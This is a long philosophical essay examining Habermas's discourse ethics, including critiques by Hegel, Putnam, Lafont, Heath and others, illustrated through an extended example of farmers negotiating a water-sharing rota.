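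McCarthy explains in his introduction to Habermas that the distinction matters because modern people have irreducibly different ideas of the good life. Philosophers can therefore no longer tell everyone how to live, but they may still be able to explain how to judge competing claims fairly. He adds that everyday deliberation is mostly pragmatic or ethical, and that a single situation can raise more than one kind of question.

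A man with a fatal illness who is considering asking a doctor to help him die faces all three kinds of question. He has pragmatic questions about drugs and clinics. He also has an ethical question about whether to die this way or wait for death as his parents did. Whether doctors may help such patients looks like a moral question, since it concerns a rule for everybody. Many liberals conclude that the rule should let each patient settle the ethical question for himself.

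But some opponents believe that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, even at his own request. Such an opponent thinks this is true for everyone, not just part of her own idea of a good life. If the others classify her belief as ethical, they have decided that she may not rely on it, but they haven't refuted it. Cases like this give some force to Kettner's complaint, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Habermas establishes the division by "terminological fiat". The opponent can also argue that patients who feel they are a burden will come under pressure to ask for death. This argument is about everyone's interests and so fits (U), but it may support only safeguards, and it isn't her main reason.

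Habermas considered a similar problem in *Justification and Application* (1993), where he allowed that abortion might have no moral solution because people's descriptions of the problem are bound up with their identities. The moral question would then become the more general one of how people with different convictions can live together on equal terms. Opponents of abortion are unlikely to accept this, since they count the fetus among those affected. We can't use (U) to settle whether they are right, because applying it requires already knowing whose interests to consider.

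### Whether norms can be separated from values

McCarthy, though sympathetic to Habermas, thought the difficulty was general. People's values shape how they understand their interests, so if they disagree deeply about what is worth wanting, they will also disagree about whether a rule is equally good for all. The patient and his opponent, for example, disagree about whether a ban on assisted dying harms or protects him.

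The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 2002 that norms depend on values for their meaning. To follow a norm against cruelty, people have to recognize cruel acts, and Putnam thought that nobody can do this reliably without understanding from within the evaluation that the word "cruel" expresses. If value judgements were just a group's preferences, the norm could hardly be more objective than they are. Habermas replied that a norm either binds people or doesn't, whereas values come in degrees, and two people can rank them differently without either being mistaken. He allowed that value judgements can be objective for those who share a form of life, but he thought that anyone who claimed more would be prescribing a good life to fellow citizens who live by other ideals. This is a political reason for keeping norms and values apart, but it doesn't refute Putnam's point that people have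 to make evaluations to apply a norm against cruelty.

In *Sources of the Self* (1989), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people who give priority to fair procedures do so because they value something, such as freedom or the dignity of rational agents. Their principle of right therefore depends on a view of the good. Habermas concedes much of this. He writes of a remnant of the good at the core of the right, meaning the solidarity in which people grow up and on which they continue to depend. He also admits that morality motivates people less when it is separated from the good life, since somebody can know what is right and still have stronger motives to do something else. He doesn't think philosophers can make up for this, because they would have to recommend one way of life to people who have others.

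Rainer Forst, who studied with Habermas, is one of the few critics who defend the division. In his view, a claim is moral, whatever its subject, when the person who makes it wants it to bind everyone. She must then give the others reciprocal and general reasons, which means she may not claim for herself what she denies to them or assume that they share her values. The opponent of assisted dying may therefore live by her belief but may not impose it on a patient who can reasonably reject its religious or metaphysical basis. Forst's version is clearer than Habermas's, and it explains how the same belief can be ethical in one setting and the basis of a moral claim in another. It helps much less with abortion, where opponents say they are defending another person, because a requirement of reciprocity can't determine who counts as a person.

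### Hegel's charge of empty formalism

G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) accused Kant of "empty formalism", arguing that a test of form alone can't produce any duties. Habermas wrote an essay denying that the charge applies to discourse ethics, and Finlayson replied that part of it does.

Hegel was wrong to claim, as he sometimes did, that every maxim passes Kant's test, since "I will break promises when convenient" fails it. His better argument concerns a man who wants to keep money that someone has left in his care without any record. Kant thought that if everyone did this, there would be no deposits. Hegel replied that a world without property or deposits is perfectly consistent, and that the man fails the test only because Kant already approves of property. Finlayson considers the example unfortunate, because the man's plan relies on trust that would be destroyed if everyone adopted it. But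 he agrees with Hegel that a test of form is unreliable. For example, nobody thinks it is wrong to follow the maxim "Always open doors for other people", but it fails the test because two people can't open the same door for each other.

Habermas answers that practical discourse gets its content from outside. The farmers arrive with a quarrel and several proposals about water, and they use (U) to examine the proposals, not to deduce a rule. Hegel also objected that universal laws are insensitive to particular cases. Habermas replies that people need a further round of argument about how to apply a norm. In this round, as the legal theorist Klaus Günther proposed, they consider all the relevant features of the situation. If Anna's barn catches fire, she may take water out of turn, and this exception doesn't count against the rota.

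Finlayson thinks the real problem is the phrase "everyone's interests", which can be read in two ways. He imagines a farming cooperative of atheist vegetarians and religious meat-eaters who all agree that it is wrong to eat pork, although neither group accepts the other's reasons. If (U) requires only that each person have some interest in the norm, the norm against pork passes, and (U) fails to separate justified norms from coincidental agreement. If (U) requires that everyone have the same interest, the norm fails, but so do many sensible ones. Everyone shares an interest in clean air, but Ben may have no interest in Anna's being able to care for her children. This stricter reading would also make it harder to agree about norms than about facts. If Anna hears the clock strike noon and Ben sees noon on his watch, they can agree about the time because each can recognize the other's reason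 without having it.

Finlayson recommends a middle position, in which a particular interest counts if everyone has an interest of the same kind, as nearly everyone has in looking after their own families. He thinks Habermas would then have to give up his sharp line between norms and values. The wording of the 1990s moves partway towards this position. It allows for each individual's differing interests and values but requires joint acceptance, and Habermas explains that in discourse reasons are no longer tied to the person who offers them. Ben can recognize hunger at the bottom of the channel as a reason for a rule without being hungry himself. The vegetarians and the believers don't recognize each other's reasons in this way, so their ban fails unless they find a further reason that both accept.

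Hegel's point about property is harder to answer. Ben may object to taking turns on the grounds that his family owns the water at the head of the channel. If the farmers take his title for granted, they will think he can reasonably refuse to give anything up, and if they think nobody can own a stream, they will dismiss his objection. Habermas can reply that they are free to examine property too, and that Kant's solitary reasoner had nobody to make him do so. But in examining it they will rely on other beliefs, about work, need and inheritance, and they can't examine everything at once. (U) still has content, because it excludes rules whose defenders have no answer for the people those rules burden. But farmers in two valleys who start from different beliefs about ownership could both apply it carefully and arrive at different rules for sharing water.

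## Whether the universalization principle follows from the rules of argument

Before the farmers apply (U), they need a reason to accept it. In 1983 Habermas thought that they had already accepted it simply by arguing about norms. If he was right, he could answer a moral sceptic with premises that the sceptic also relies on.

### The 1983 derivation

The argument runs like this:

1. Anyone who seriously argues has to presuppose the rules of discourse, which include everyone's right to speak and to express needs.
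2. Anyone who discusses whether people ought to adopt a norm has at least a rough idea of what it means to justify one.
3. So anyone who argues about norms has implicitly accepted (U), which makes a norm valid only if everyone affected can accept what its general observance would do to everyone's interests.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Logi Gunnarsson calls this kind of argument "rationalist" because it derives a substantive moral conclusion from minimal premises. He argues that all of Habermas's attempts at such an argument fail.

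The argument fails for a second imagined valley, whose farmers live by a charter that its founder wrote three centuries ago. They believe the charter binds them whatever the consequences. When two of them quarrel over water, anyone may come to the meeting and dispute any reading of the text. A mother says that her children will go hungry. The others believe her and are sorry, but they answer that hunger has no bearing on what the charter requires. She agrees, because she believes in the charter too. These farmers satisfy both premises, since they have kept the rules of discourse and they know what it means to justify a norm, which for them is to find it in the charter. Yet they haven't accepted (U), because they don't think anyone's interests decide whether a norm is valid. The rules of discourse allowed the mother to express her need but didn't require the others to count it when judging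 the norm.

The farmers also have to let people question the charter, as a defender may point out, and somebody may well ask why a dead man's wishes should bind them. But if the others answer that God inspired him, and everyone is honestly convinced, they still haven't broken a rule. Their reasons may be bad, but the rules of discourse only govern how people exchange reasons and don't determine which reasons are good.

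People who care about interests can also reject (U). The utilitarian in the drought example lets all three groups speak and counts everyone's benefits equally. He still puts the upper farms first, and will say that the bottom group could agree if it understood his argument. Neither premise requires, as (U) does, that each person be able to accept the consequences.

Whether (U) follows therefore depends largely on what it means to justify a norm. If it means showing that the norm is equally good for everyone affected, (U) follows easily, but the charter farmers and the utilitarian will reject that premise. They will accept the weaker premise that it means only giving reasons that could convince the others, but (U) doesn't follow from it. Finlayson argued in 2000 that the derivation is impossible, not merely unfinished. The charter valley illustrates the problem, because if the premises can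 be true while the conclusion is false, the derivation needs another premise.

The revisions of the 1990s made the universalization principle (U) harder to derive, because they strengthened it and weakened the discourse principle (D), a premise of the derivation.

Habermas nevertheless sketched a derivation of the principle in 1998. He starts from inclusion, equal voice, sincerity and freedom from pressure, and infers from the first two that only reasons giving equal weight to everyone's interests can influence the outcome. But the charter meeting had all four features, and hunger had no influence on its outcome. When the farmers discuss whether the channel leaks, they also have an equal right to speak, yet nobody's interests get any weight.

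Critics have often called the argument circular, saying that Habermas builds morality into the rules. Habermas replies that inclusion means only free access to the discussion, and that equal voice and truthfulness are duties people have as arguers, not moral duties. This answers the charge of circularity well, but the less moral content the rules have, the harder it is to derive a moral principle from them.

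Ndayambaje (2017), in *What Goes Wrong in Habermas's Pragmatic Justification of (U)?*, offers a different diagnosis. He describes the presuppositions of argument as "fiduciary", meaning that people hold them on trust. Anna has to trust that the others are sincere and that nobody has threatened them, or she would have no reason to talk to them. But her trust that a meeting was fair doesn't prove that whatever it approves is fair to everyone. Ndayambaje also distinguishes perspectival from comprehensive universalization. In the channel example, Ben might universalize perspectivally when he judges from his own farm that his rule is right for everybody, and comprehensively when he considers how it looks from every farm. Someone who claims that a norm is right does seem committed to perspectival universalization, but he needs a further reason to accept the comprehensive kind, which (U) requires.

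### What the repairs add

The American philosopher William Rehg tried to close the gap without begging the question. In work published in 1991 and 1994, he spelled out both premises more fully and added an assumption about the context in which people argue, which he considered fairly innocuous. Habermas cited Rehg's interpretation with approval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followers and critics agree that the derivation fails, with Rehg as the only possible exception. An assumption of this sort can help a good deal if the farmers want incompatible things and no charter settles the matter, because it's hard to see what they could discuss other than what each rule would do to them. But the farmers in the other valley do have a charter, so they could reject the assumption, and the utilitarian could accept it and still want to add up the results.

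The German philosopher Konrad Ott tried to justify (D) and (U) together through a weaker link than logical entailment. He treated them as pragmatic implications, which are things a speaker conveys by saying something, although they don't follow logically from the words. Perhaps someone who proposes a norm to others conveys that they could all accept its effects on them, much as someone who asserts something conveys that he believes it. But then proposing a norm while denying that everyone could accept its effects should sound as odd as asserting something while denying that one believes it. "This is the rule, and it binds you however badly you fare under it" is harsh, but people have said such things for centuries and been understood.

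One can also put the missing premise into the description of moral norms. Corredor's *Norms in Deliberation* presents Habermas as getting (U) by specifying (D) for norms that people can justify if and only if they give equal consideration to the interests of everyone possibly involved. The step to (U) is then short, because the description already includes equal consideration. But the same dispute arises over whether a particular norm, such as one about water, belongs to this class.

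Seyla Benhabib preferred to state the moral premises openly. She considered (U) redundant and wanted to support (D) with two principles. "Universal respect" means recognizing everyone who can speak and act as a participant in moral conversation, and "egalitarian reciprocity" means giving each of them the same right to speak, raise topics and demand reasons. Farmers who treat one another this way will hear about the failed harvest at the bottom of the channel even without a separate principle about interests. Benhabib is more candid than Habermas about her premises, but she gives up trying to persuade a sceptic on his own terms, since a slave owner can simply deny that he owes his slaves respect.

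If discourse theory needs a moral premise, one candidate is the Principle of Generic Consistency, from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Toddington (2006), in *The moral truth about discourse theory*, argues that without it we can't justify claims about authority or distribution, even if we accept Habermas's analysis of communication and Alexy's rules. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, must therefore claim a right to them, and must grant the same right to every other agent. This would give the bottom group a claim to water even if Ben never argued with anybody. But many critics have doubted the step from needing something to having a right to it, and it looks uncomfortably like Hoppe's step from using one's body to owning it.

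### Dropping (U) or defending less of it

In *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*, Joseph Heath gives two reasons for abandoning (U) that don't depend on the failed derivation. Abizadeh's *In Defence of the Universalization Principle in Discourse Ethics* (2005) replies to both. Heath objects that (U) grounds moral validity in interests, which he considers a remnant of foundationalism. Habermas rejects secure foundations elsewhere, yet under (U) every justification of a norm seems to end with what somebody needs or wants. Heath also objects that Habermas uses (U) to guarantee that people will converge on common interests. People who argue honestly may find that they have no common interest strong enough to settle their dispute.

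Abizadeh answers that (U) merely places a "welfarist constraint" on moral justification. Whatever other reasons people give for a norm, they have to consider how people would fare under it. This doesn't make interests a foundation, since the others can still ask Ben whether he really needs to flood his field. Abizadeh also thinks discourse ethics needs (U) to explain what validity consists in and to distinguish it from any particular agreement. If all twenty farmers agree on a rota that will ruin one of them because none has noticed that her well is failing, they have made a mistake that a theory equating validity with their agreement couldn't explain.

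He concedes more on convergence. Since people disagree about values, he would let validity rest on "reasonable accommodation" where nobody can expect a rational consensus. On assisted dying, for example, the two sides might both accept a law that permits it but lets doctors refuse to take part. This is sensible, but opponents might accept such a law because it is fair to them or because they expect to lose the vote, and only the first reason looks like moral justification. His proposal therefore depends on defining "reasonable" in a way that separates the two. Abizadeh gives good reasons for keeping (U) within discourse ethics, but he doesn't give the charter farmers a reason to adopt it.

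Many others share Heath's worry about convergence. According to Finlayson, in *What are ‘universalizable interests’?*, many critics think (U) is too restrictive to be a necessary condition of moral validity. They conclude that discourse ethics fails as a theory of moral norms and succeeds only as a theory of democratic legitimacy.

In 2014 Heath proposed to "reboot" discourse ethics from its early version. Habermas had originally connected moral argument to the claim to rightness that people make in ordinary speech, such as the professor's claim that she may properly ask a student for water. He later reserved (U) for a narrower class of strict moral norms, which have little to do with such requests. Heath thinks this undercut the original argument, because Habermas could no longer say that people commit themselves to (U) through the claims they make whenever they talk. Heath would return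 to a theory less like Kant's and more like that of the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who studied morality as a system of rules that societies maintain. It would explain how people's dependence on language helps them develop increasingly cooperative institutions, and it wouldn't need a correct formulation of (U). Such an explanation might well be worth having, but it wouldn't tell Anna whether Ben's rule is wrong.

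### (U) as the best explanation

By the 1990s Habermas was presenting (U) as a proposal he had reached by abduction, an everyday kind of inference. For example, if Anna finds the ground wet beside the channel and sees that less water is reaching her field, she infers that the channel leaks, because a leak would explain both. She may be wrong, since somebody could have emptied a tank there while Ben was taking more water than usual.

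Habermas introduces his proposal with a story that he says could have happened. The members of a community no longer share beliefs about how to live, but they still argue about right and wrong as if there were answers. He assumes they want to settle their conflicts by talking, without violence or mere compromise. They try and fail to agree on a new idea of the good life. All they still share is the practice of deliberation, so they look there for an impartial standard. (D) describes what valid norms would have to be like, and (U) is a proposal for finding them. The participants may be satisfied with (U) as long as it proves useful and doesn't lead to results that seem plainly wrong. Habermas expects it to select norms such as those that express human rights.

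Finlayson thinks (U) is best understood as an inference to the best explanation. (U) explains fairly well why people without a common religion still regard some norms as justified and others, such as those that permit slavery, as unjustifiable. But to be the best explanation, it has to explain this better than its rivals do, and Scanlon's principle of reasonable rejection also condemns slavery. Utilitarians usually condemn it too. To choose among these theories, people have to rely on moral judgements about harder cases, such as whether it is right to leave the bottom group with one unit so that the others can have ten. The sceptic doesn't accept such judgements as evidence, so this argument can't persuade him.

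### The appeal to modernization

Habermas also saw that a philosopher might find (U) natural because of the culture he grew up in. He thought deriving (U) from the rules of argument could dispel this suspicion, but he added that (U) also needs support from a theory of modernization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ott and Finlayson agree that it does. If the derivation fails, most of the support for (U) has to come from the theory of modernization.

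In that theory, Habermas treats some historical change as collective learning. People in traditional societies, he says, get their picture of the world and their rules of conduct from the same religious authorities. When these authorities lose their influence, people learn to separate questions of fact from questions of right and to demand reasons for the answers to both. Habermas compares this to how individuals progress through Kohlberg's stages.

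He needs the idea of learning because of people like the charter farmers. Suppose their grandchildren stop believing in the charter. If their beliefs have merely changed, (U) suits the grandchildren but not the grandparents, and nobody has shown that either generation is right. The history supports (U) as a principle for everyone only if the grandchildren have learned something, as people once learned that heavier stones don't fall faster, because then the grandparents were mistaken.

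Finlayson pointed out that this reasoning is circular. If Habermas supports his moral theory with his account of modernization, he can't use the moral theory as evidence for that account. He needs some other reason to count the loss of the charter as progress. Better science isn't a sufficient reason, because a society can improve its physics without improving its morals.

### The charge of Eurocentrism

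Enrique Dussel, an Argentine philosopher who worked in Mexico, argued in 1993 that Europe didn't become modern by itself. He dated modernity from 1492 because he thought Europeans came to see themselves as the centre of history by conquering other peoples. In 2016 the American philosopher Amy Allen built on this criticism. If modernization is a learning process, and Europe has gone furthest in it, then other societies seem stuck at earlier stages of Europe's development. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen and Dussel both accuse Habermas of ultimately asserting that European modernity is developmentally superior.

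*Intercultural Dialogue and the Universal Claims of Post-Metaphysical Reason*, a review of Habermas's late history of philosophy, asks whether he takes enough account of the fact that Enlightenment thinkers hardly noticed the Haitian Revolution, and that slavery lasted well into the nineteenth century despite the ideas of equality circulating at the time. Colonial governments also often claimed that the people they ruled hadn't yet learned to govern themselves, which is an awkward precedent for any theory of collective learning.

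Habermas can reply that argument isn't a European invention. He assumes, plausibly, that people in every culture argue and have no substitute for arguing. Around 1580, for instance, the Mughal emperor Akbar had Muslims, Hindus, Jains and Christians debate religion at his court. But the universality of argument supports only the neutrality of (D). Habermas seems to recognize this, since he then admits that ethnocentric assumptions may have slipped into (U).

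A stronger reply is that an idea can come from one place and be valid elsewhere. The enslaved people who rebelled in Haiti turned the language of equal rights against their French owners, and critics who object that Europeans silenced the people they colonized are themselves appealing to a norm of inclusion. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects (U) because of where it came from, but Allen is willing to keep using norms of equality and inclusion. She denies only that history has shown them to be the result of superior development. Habermas uses modernization as evidence for (U), so he can't treat modernization as only an account of where (U) came from.

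Habermas could drop the claim about learning and make (U) conditional. People who have lost a common way of life, and who want neither to fight nor to bargain, would then have good reason to try (U). This applies in Lagos or Mumbai as much as in Frankfurt, and it doesn't rank societies. But it doesn't cover the valley with the charter, and it assumes that people want to settle conflicts by argument. That would put Habermas closer to Kant, who also had to begin with a moral commitment he couldn't prove.

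### What a hypothesis can still do

Kettner thinks these retreats amount to the "disappearance" of the original project, which was to show that the moral point of view comes with successful communication. He is right that the proof is gone, but (U) is still useful as a hypothesis. Anna can propose it to Ben, ask whether he has a better test, and hold him to it if he accepts. They can also revise it. The rule about green sluices, for example, is a reason to doubt that every norm that passes is morally binding, but not to doubt that valid norms have to pass. Anna's objection to Ben's keeping critics out of the meeting still stands, because it depends on the rules of argument and not on (U).

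But Ben can now follow all those rules, reject (U), and defend his custom by adding up the gains, without contradicting himself. To answer him, Anna has to explain why eight extra units for the upper farms don't make up for a failed harvest at the bottom of the channel. That is a moral argument, and she can't replace it with one about what Ben presupposes when he talks to her.

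## Actual agreement, imagined agreement and moral validity

Suppose Anna wins the moral argument, and after a long and open discussion all twenty farmers agree to take turns. Their agreement might matter in two ways. It might be good evidence of something already true, as when four doctors agree that a man's leg is broken, or it might make something true, as when two people become engaged by agreeing to marry. Habermas thinks that agreement on a moral norm does something of both. In his 1998 text, he writes that it expresses people's fallible reason, because they convince one another that the norm deserves recognition, and also their freedom, because they make the rule they live under. But people can freely adopt a bad rule, like the earlier rota that would ruin a farmer because nobody had noticed that her well was failing.

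### Truth after the consensus theory

In the early 1970s Habermas also explained truth in terms of agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1971 lectures, which make "the potential assent of all others" the condition for a statement's truth. On this theory, someone who says that the channel leaks is claiming that everyone would come to agree if they could discuss it for long enough under ideal conditions.

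The theory gets the dependence backwards, since the leak would be the reason people agreed that the channel leaks. The theory has some appeal because people can check a statement only by gathering evidence and arguing about it, but some truths are beyond the reach of any discussion. If nobody measured the water in the channel on a certain day in 1820, there was still an exact amount in it, though even the best discussion today couldn't settle how much. A defender might add someone with a gauge to the ideal discussion, but then the water would determine the answer and the participants would only report it.

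Habermas soon saw such difficulties, and he never allowed his main essay on the theory to appear in English. In *Truth and Justification*, published in German in 1999, he held that the objective world makes statements true, so a belief may be false however well people have justified it. He explained this by describing how people act. The farmers rely on the sluice without thinking about it, and when it jams they have to examine what they took for granted. Once they agree on the cause, they go back to relying on their beliefs, which may fail again.

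Habermas did not revise his account of morality in the same way. He wrote that a "right" norm means one that would be acceptable to everyone concerned under ideal conditions of justification, and that it doesn't have to match anything beyond that. This is because people's relations with one another, unlike rivers and sluices, depend on what people do. He still thought rightness resembles truth, because people who argue about a norm assume that there is one correct answer.

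### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont criticized this asymmetry in her inaugural lecture at Frankfurt in 2001. Lafont (2002), in *Realismo y constructivismo en la Teoría moral kantiana*, accepts the new account of truth and argues that Habermas needs a similar one for rightness. She starts from the fact that people talk about justice as if there were something to get right. They don't say that a norm used to be just and has since become unjust. Lafont thinks there is something to get right, which is whether the norm is equally in everyone's interest.

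This makes sense only if human beings share some interests. Lafont means interests that nobody can rationally give up, because people need them met to go on living as rational beings. Her opponents also believe that people have interests, so she isn't introducing any mysterious moral objects. They deny only that everyone shares any interests of this kind, and she grants that whether everyone does is an empirical question.

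She then asks what "ideal conditions" could mean. They might be conditions people can try to meet, such as letting everyone speak and using the information they have. But the farmers could meet these conditions and still not know about the well. If whatever they accept is right by definition, nobody can later say their rota was a mistake. Lafont quotes Ernst Tugendhat, who objected that on such a view the agreement people actually reach decides the matter. The agreement is then a collective choice, and the real issue is who shares in the power to choose.

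Alternatively, the ideal conditions might rule out every mistake, so that the participants know every effect the norm will ever have on anyone. They would then accept only norms that really are right. But it would be uninformative to define the right norms as those that such people would accept for reasons that show the norms are right. The participants would also have no need to talk, because they couldn't be wrong and so would learn nothing from objections.

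Lafont concludes that people use discourse to discover whether a norm is right, and need it because they have no infallible method. Habermas had written that when a norm passes the test, its claim to validity carries an index of time and knowledge. Lafont replies that only the claim that a norm is justified can carry such an index, because a norm isn't right as of a certain date.

| Position | What makes the claim valid | What agreement under ideal conditions does |
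|---|---|---|
| Habermas on truth, early 1970s | Everyone would agree to it | Makes it true |
| Habermas on truth, 1999 | The world is as the statement says | Gives evidence that it is true |
| Habermas on rightness, 1999 | Everyone concerned could accept the norm | Makes it right |
| Lafont on rightness | The norm is equally in everyone's interest | Gives evidence that it is right |

Habermas can reply that the farmers made a mistake about a fact, and that a better-informed discussion would have rejected their rota. But if the participants know all the facts and still have to evaluate them, it is less obvious that anything remains for them to discover. In the drought example, one rule gave the upper groups nine units each and the bottom group, where water seeps away, five. If five is enough to live on, the interests that nobody can give up don't favour either this rule or equal turns. Lafont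 can say that only one of them serves everyone equally, but the farmers disagree about what "equally" requires, and perhaps their agreement helps to settle that. So Lafont seems right about serious harm, while Habermas may still be right about how to share what is left once everyone has enough.

López de Lizaga (2008), in *Ética del discurso y realismo moral*, argues that Lafont's realism raises problems that are hard to solve within discourse ethics. But Habermas's own view has a problem like the one in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. According to *Habermasian Constructivism* (2020), every theory that derives moral norms from a procedure faces a similar dilemma about the procedure's rules. If the rules are moral, the theory assumes some of the morality it was meant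 to explain. If they aren't, it is unclear why anyone morally ought to follow the results. Habermas takes the rules to be non-moral, as his reply to the charge of circularity shows, so he still has to explain why their results bind the farmers outside the discussion. Lafont can say the procedure is good at finding out what is in everyone's interest, but Habermas can't say this if the procedure also determines what counts as right.

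### The demand for real dialogue

Habermas asks for more than most philosophers in Kant's tradition do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person's moral judgement is fully reasonable only if it comes from actual discourse with everyone affected. The person needs the others' reasonable agreement, and asking what they think before deciding alone isn't enough.

Part of Habermas's case is that people misjudge one another's lives, as Ben does when he imagines himself at the bottom of the channel with his own savings. This is a good reason to ask people, but a visitor who spent a year in each household might learn enough to write a fair rota by herself. Habermas also says that each person's "yes" or "no" is his own and that nobody else can supply it, so the visitor can't accept the rota for Ben, however well she knows him. This explains why Habermas wants agreement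 and not just information, but it assumes that people's acceptance helps to make a norm right. If Lafont is correct, the visitor's rota may be right before any farmer has seen it, although she might still wrong them by imposing it.

The philosopher Christopher McMahon argued in 2000 that (U) is ambiguous about what people do when they agree. On the weak reading, each farmer judges for himself which norm would satisfy everyone's interests, and their judgements coincide. On the strong reading, which McMahon attributes to Habermas and Rehg, the farmers make a single joint judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he makes two objections to the strong reading. First, if no norm is valid until everyone has judged it valid together, each farmer has to wait for the others, and none has a reason to reach a verdict from his own point of view. Second, as soon as one farmer departs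 from the norm, the joint judgement no longer exists and the norm stops being valid, so the others can't criticize him for breaking it.

Neither objection is quite decisive. People often make conditional judgements. When four friends lift a piano, each is ready to lift if the others are. Anna can likewise find the reasons for the rota convincing and wait to hear whether anyone has an objection she has missed. And when Ben breaks the rota by opening the sluice at night, he may still accept it, and may feel guilty the next morning. Besides, (U) concerns what everyone could accept, which doesn't change when somebody misbehaves. But if validity depends on what people could accept, it is hard to see what accepting it together adds. The weak reading, on which the farmers correct one another's judgements and each then decides individually, seems to capture most of what is attractive in the demand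 for dialogue. On that reading, Habermas differs from Kant only in degree.

### Advocates for people who can't take part

An actual discussion often can't include everyone affected, because some of them are babies and some won't be born for decades. Habermas therefore allows advocatory discourse, in which participants argue on behalf of people who can't take part.

Parents at the bottom of the channel can say that their baby will need clean water. According to *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, Apel treated all human needs as potential claims, which count as far as people can justify them to one another by argument. A baby's thirst therefore counts even though she can't mention it. But Apel also relied on a substantial moral assumption, that no individual human interest should be sacrificed unnecessarily, and this seems to protect the baby more than argument does. Older children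 can speak for themselves to some extent. Stojanov (2023), in *Inclusive Universalism as a Normative Principle of Education*, argues that discourse ethics implies including them as children, with their own way of seeing things, but that the theory must be expanded and corrected before it can do so.

A baby will grow up and be able to say whether her parents represented her well. People who farm the valley in eighty years will also be able to judge their advocates, but by then the groundwater may be gone. Suppose one advocate wants to leave them the groundwater and another wants to use it now and build them a reservoir. Neither can ask these future farmers which they would prefer, but both can be sure that they will need water. Advocates are therefore most reliable about the basic needs Lafont had in mind and least reliable about how people will want to live.

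Animals can never correct their advocates. The German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences reports that Habermas doesn't regard them as full partners in discourse, but thinks human beings have a responsibility towards them that is analogous to a moral one, because at least the more developed animals can take part in our social interactions. This reasoning supports a responsibility towards Anna's dog fairly well, but gives much less support for one towards the trout in the river below, which hardly interact with the farmers but will die if the farmers take too much water.

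*The discourse principle and those affected* argues that Habermas's discourse principle becomes unsatisfactory once we count all future persons and all non-persons that matter morally. It proposes that moral standing comes in degrees, and that we should rely more on informed deliberation on behalf of others about needs and the good life, and less on participation and consensus.

Advocacy also threatens the contrast between real and imagined agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an actual discourse might have only two participants, while those affected might include every moral being, born and unborn. If Anna and Ben imagine what everyone else would say, they are doing much the same as Anna would do alone. The encyclopedia concludes that Habermas can no longer claim that their dialogue is a better way to reach moral knowledge than her solitary reflection.

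This goes a little too far, because Ben may notice something that Anna has overlooked, and two people who dislike each other are quite good at finding faults in each other's reasoning. But they gain only better evidence, since neither can give the baby's agreement. Habermas might say that the baby could accept the norm if she were able to argue. Yet whether she would accept it then depends on whether it is good for her now, so her imagined agreement doesn't make the norm right. With animals, he can avoid the problem by calling our responsibility to them merely analogous to a moral one. He can hardly say this about babies, because the norm against neglecting them is as strict as any. Babies are therefore a strong case for Lafont's view that a norm can be right because of what it does to people.

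### One person who keeps refusing

Suppose nineteen farmers accept the rota and one, Ruth, does not. She knows the facts and has heard every argument. She would get the same amount of water either way, so she isn't bargaining. She thinks large families should get more water than small ones, and after months of discussion she still says no.

(U) doesn't give Ruth a veto, just as it didn't give Ben one, because it depends only on what everyone could accept under ideal conditions. So the nineteen can say that she would agree if she reasoned better. But she can say the same about them, and their greater number doesn't settle the matter. They also can't define ideal conditions as those under which she would agree, because this is the empty kind of idealization that Lafont criticized.

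Discourse theorists have a more modest answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Rehg, says that people can achieve at best a partial justification for many moral rules. The arguments for such a rule don't convince everybody, but nobody has conclusively defeated them in discussion with people the participants regard as reasonable. So the nineteen can still believe that the rota is right, but they shouldn't tell Ruth that the question is closed, and they owe her an answer if she finds a new argument.

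This is sensible advice about what to believe, but the farmers also have to decide who opens a gate tomorrow. If they wait for Ruth, Ben's old custom continues, which nineteen people have rejected. They will probably have to vote, and whether a vote can give them the right to overrule her is a question for Habermas's theory of democracy. His moral theory doesn't settle whether they may force her to comply.

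The advice is more useful if agreement is evidence, because the nineteen can then ask what Ruth's refusal is about. If she were refusing because her well had begun to smell of mud, her refusal should outweigh their agreement, since she knows the state of her well and they don't. But her view about large families doesn't depend on private knowledge. Nineteen careful people have considered it and remain unconvinced, which is some evidence against it, though they may all share a prejudice. A slave owner's refusal to accept a norm against slavery would count for very little, because the people he enslaves know far more about slavery than he does.

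### Günther on applying norms

The farmers can't foresee every situation in which someone will appeal to their rota, and Habermas doesn't think they have to. When people justify a norm, they only need to consider the consequences they can foresee with the information and reasons they have. Klaus Günther's proposal to treat application as a separate kind of discourse, which earlier allowed Anna to save her barn, covers many of the situations they can't foresee.

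Suppose Anna has promised a neighbour to open his gate at ten, and just before ten her son breaks his arm. The norms of keeping promises and helping injured people are both valid, but she can't follow both. In a discourse of application, people assume that the norms are valid and compare interpretations of the situation to decide which norm is appropriate. Anna sees an emergency, whereas her neighbour may point out that Anna's husband could drive the boy to hospital. Only those immediately involved have to find the answer acceptable, which is a much smaller group than (U) requires. Even some of them can't always take part, as when a family and its doctors have to decide about a patient in a coma.

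Günther's separation makes (U) much easier to use, because the farmers don't have to write every exception into the norm. But it is hard to keep application entirely apart from justification. When Anna and her neighbour decide that a broken arm matters more than a late watering, they seem to rely on a more specific norm, and somebody could ask whether everyone could accept that one. And if half the farmers have emergencies every summer, they will start to doubt the rota itself. The distinction also doesn't help the farmer with the failing well, since the rota ruins her even when everyone applies it as intended.

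### Apel's Part B

A discourse of application still assumes that people are willing to follow valid norms. Apel thought that discourse ethics needed a second part, "Part B", for situations where others can't be relied on to do so. He developed it in *Diskurs und Verantwortung* ("Discourse and Responsibility", 1988).

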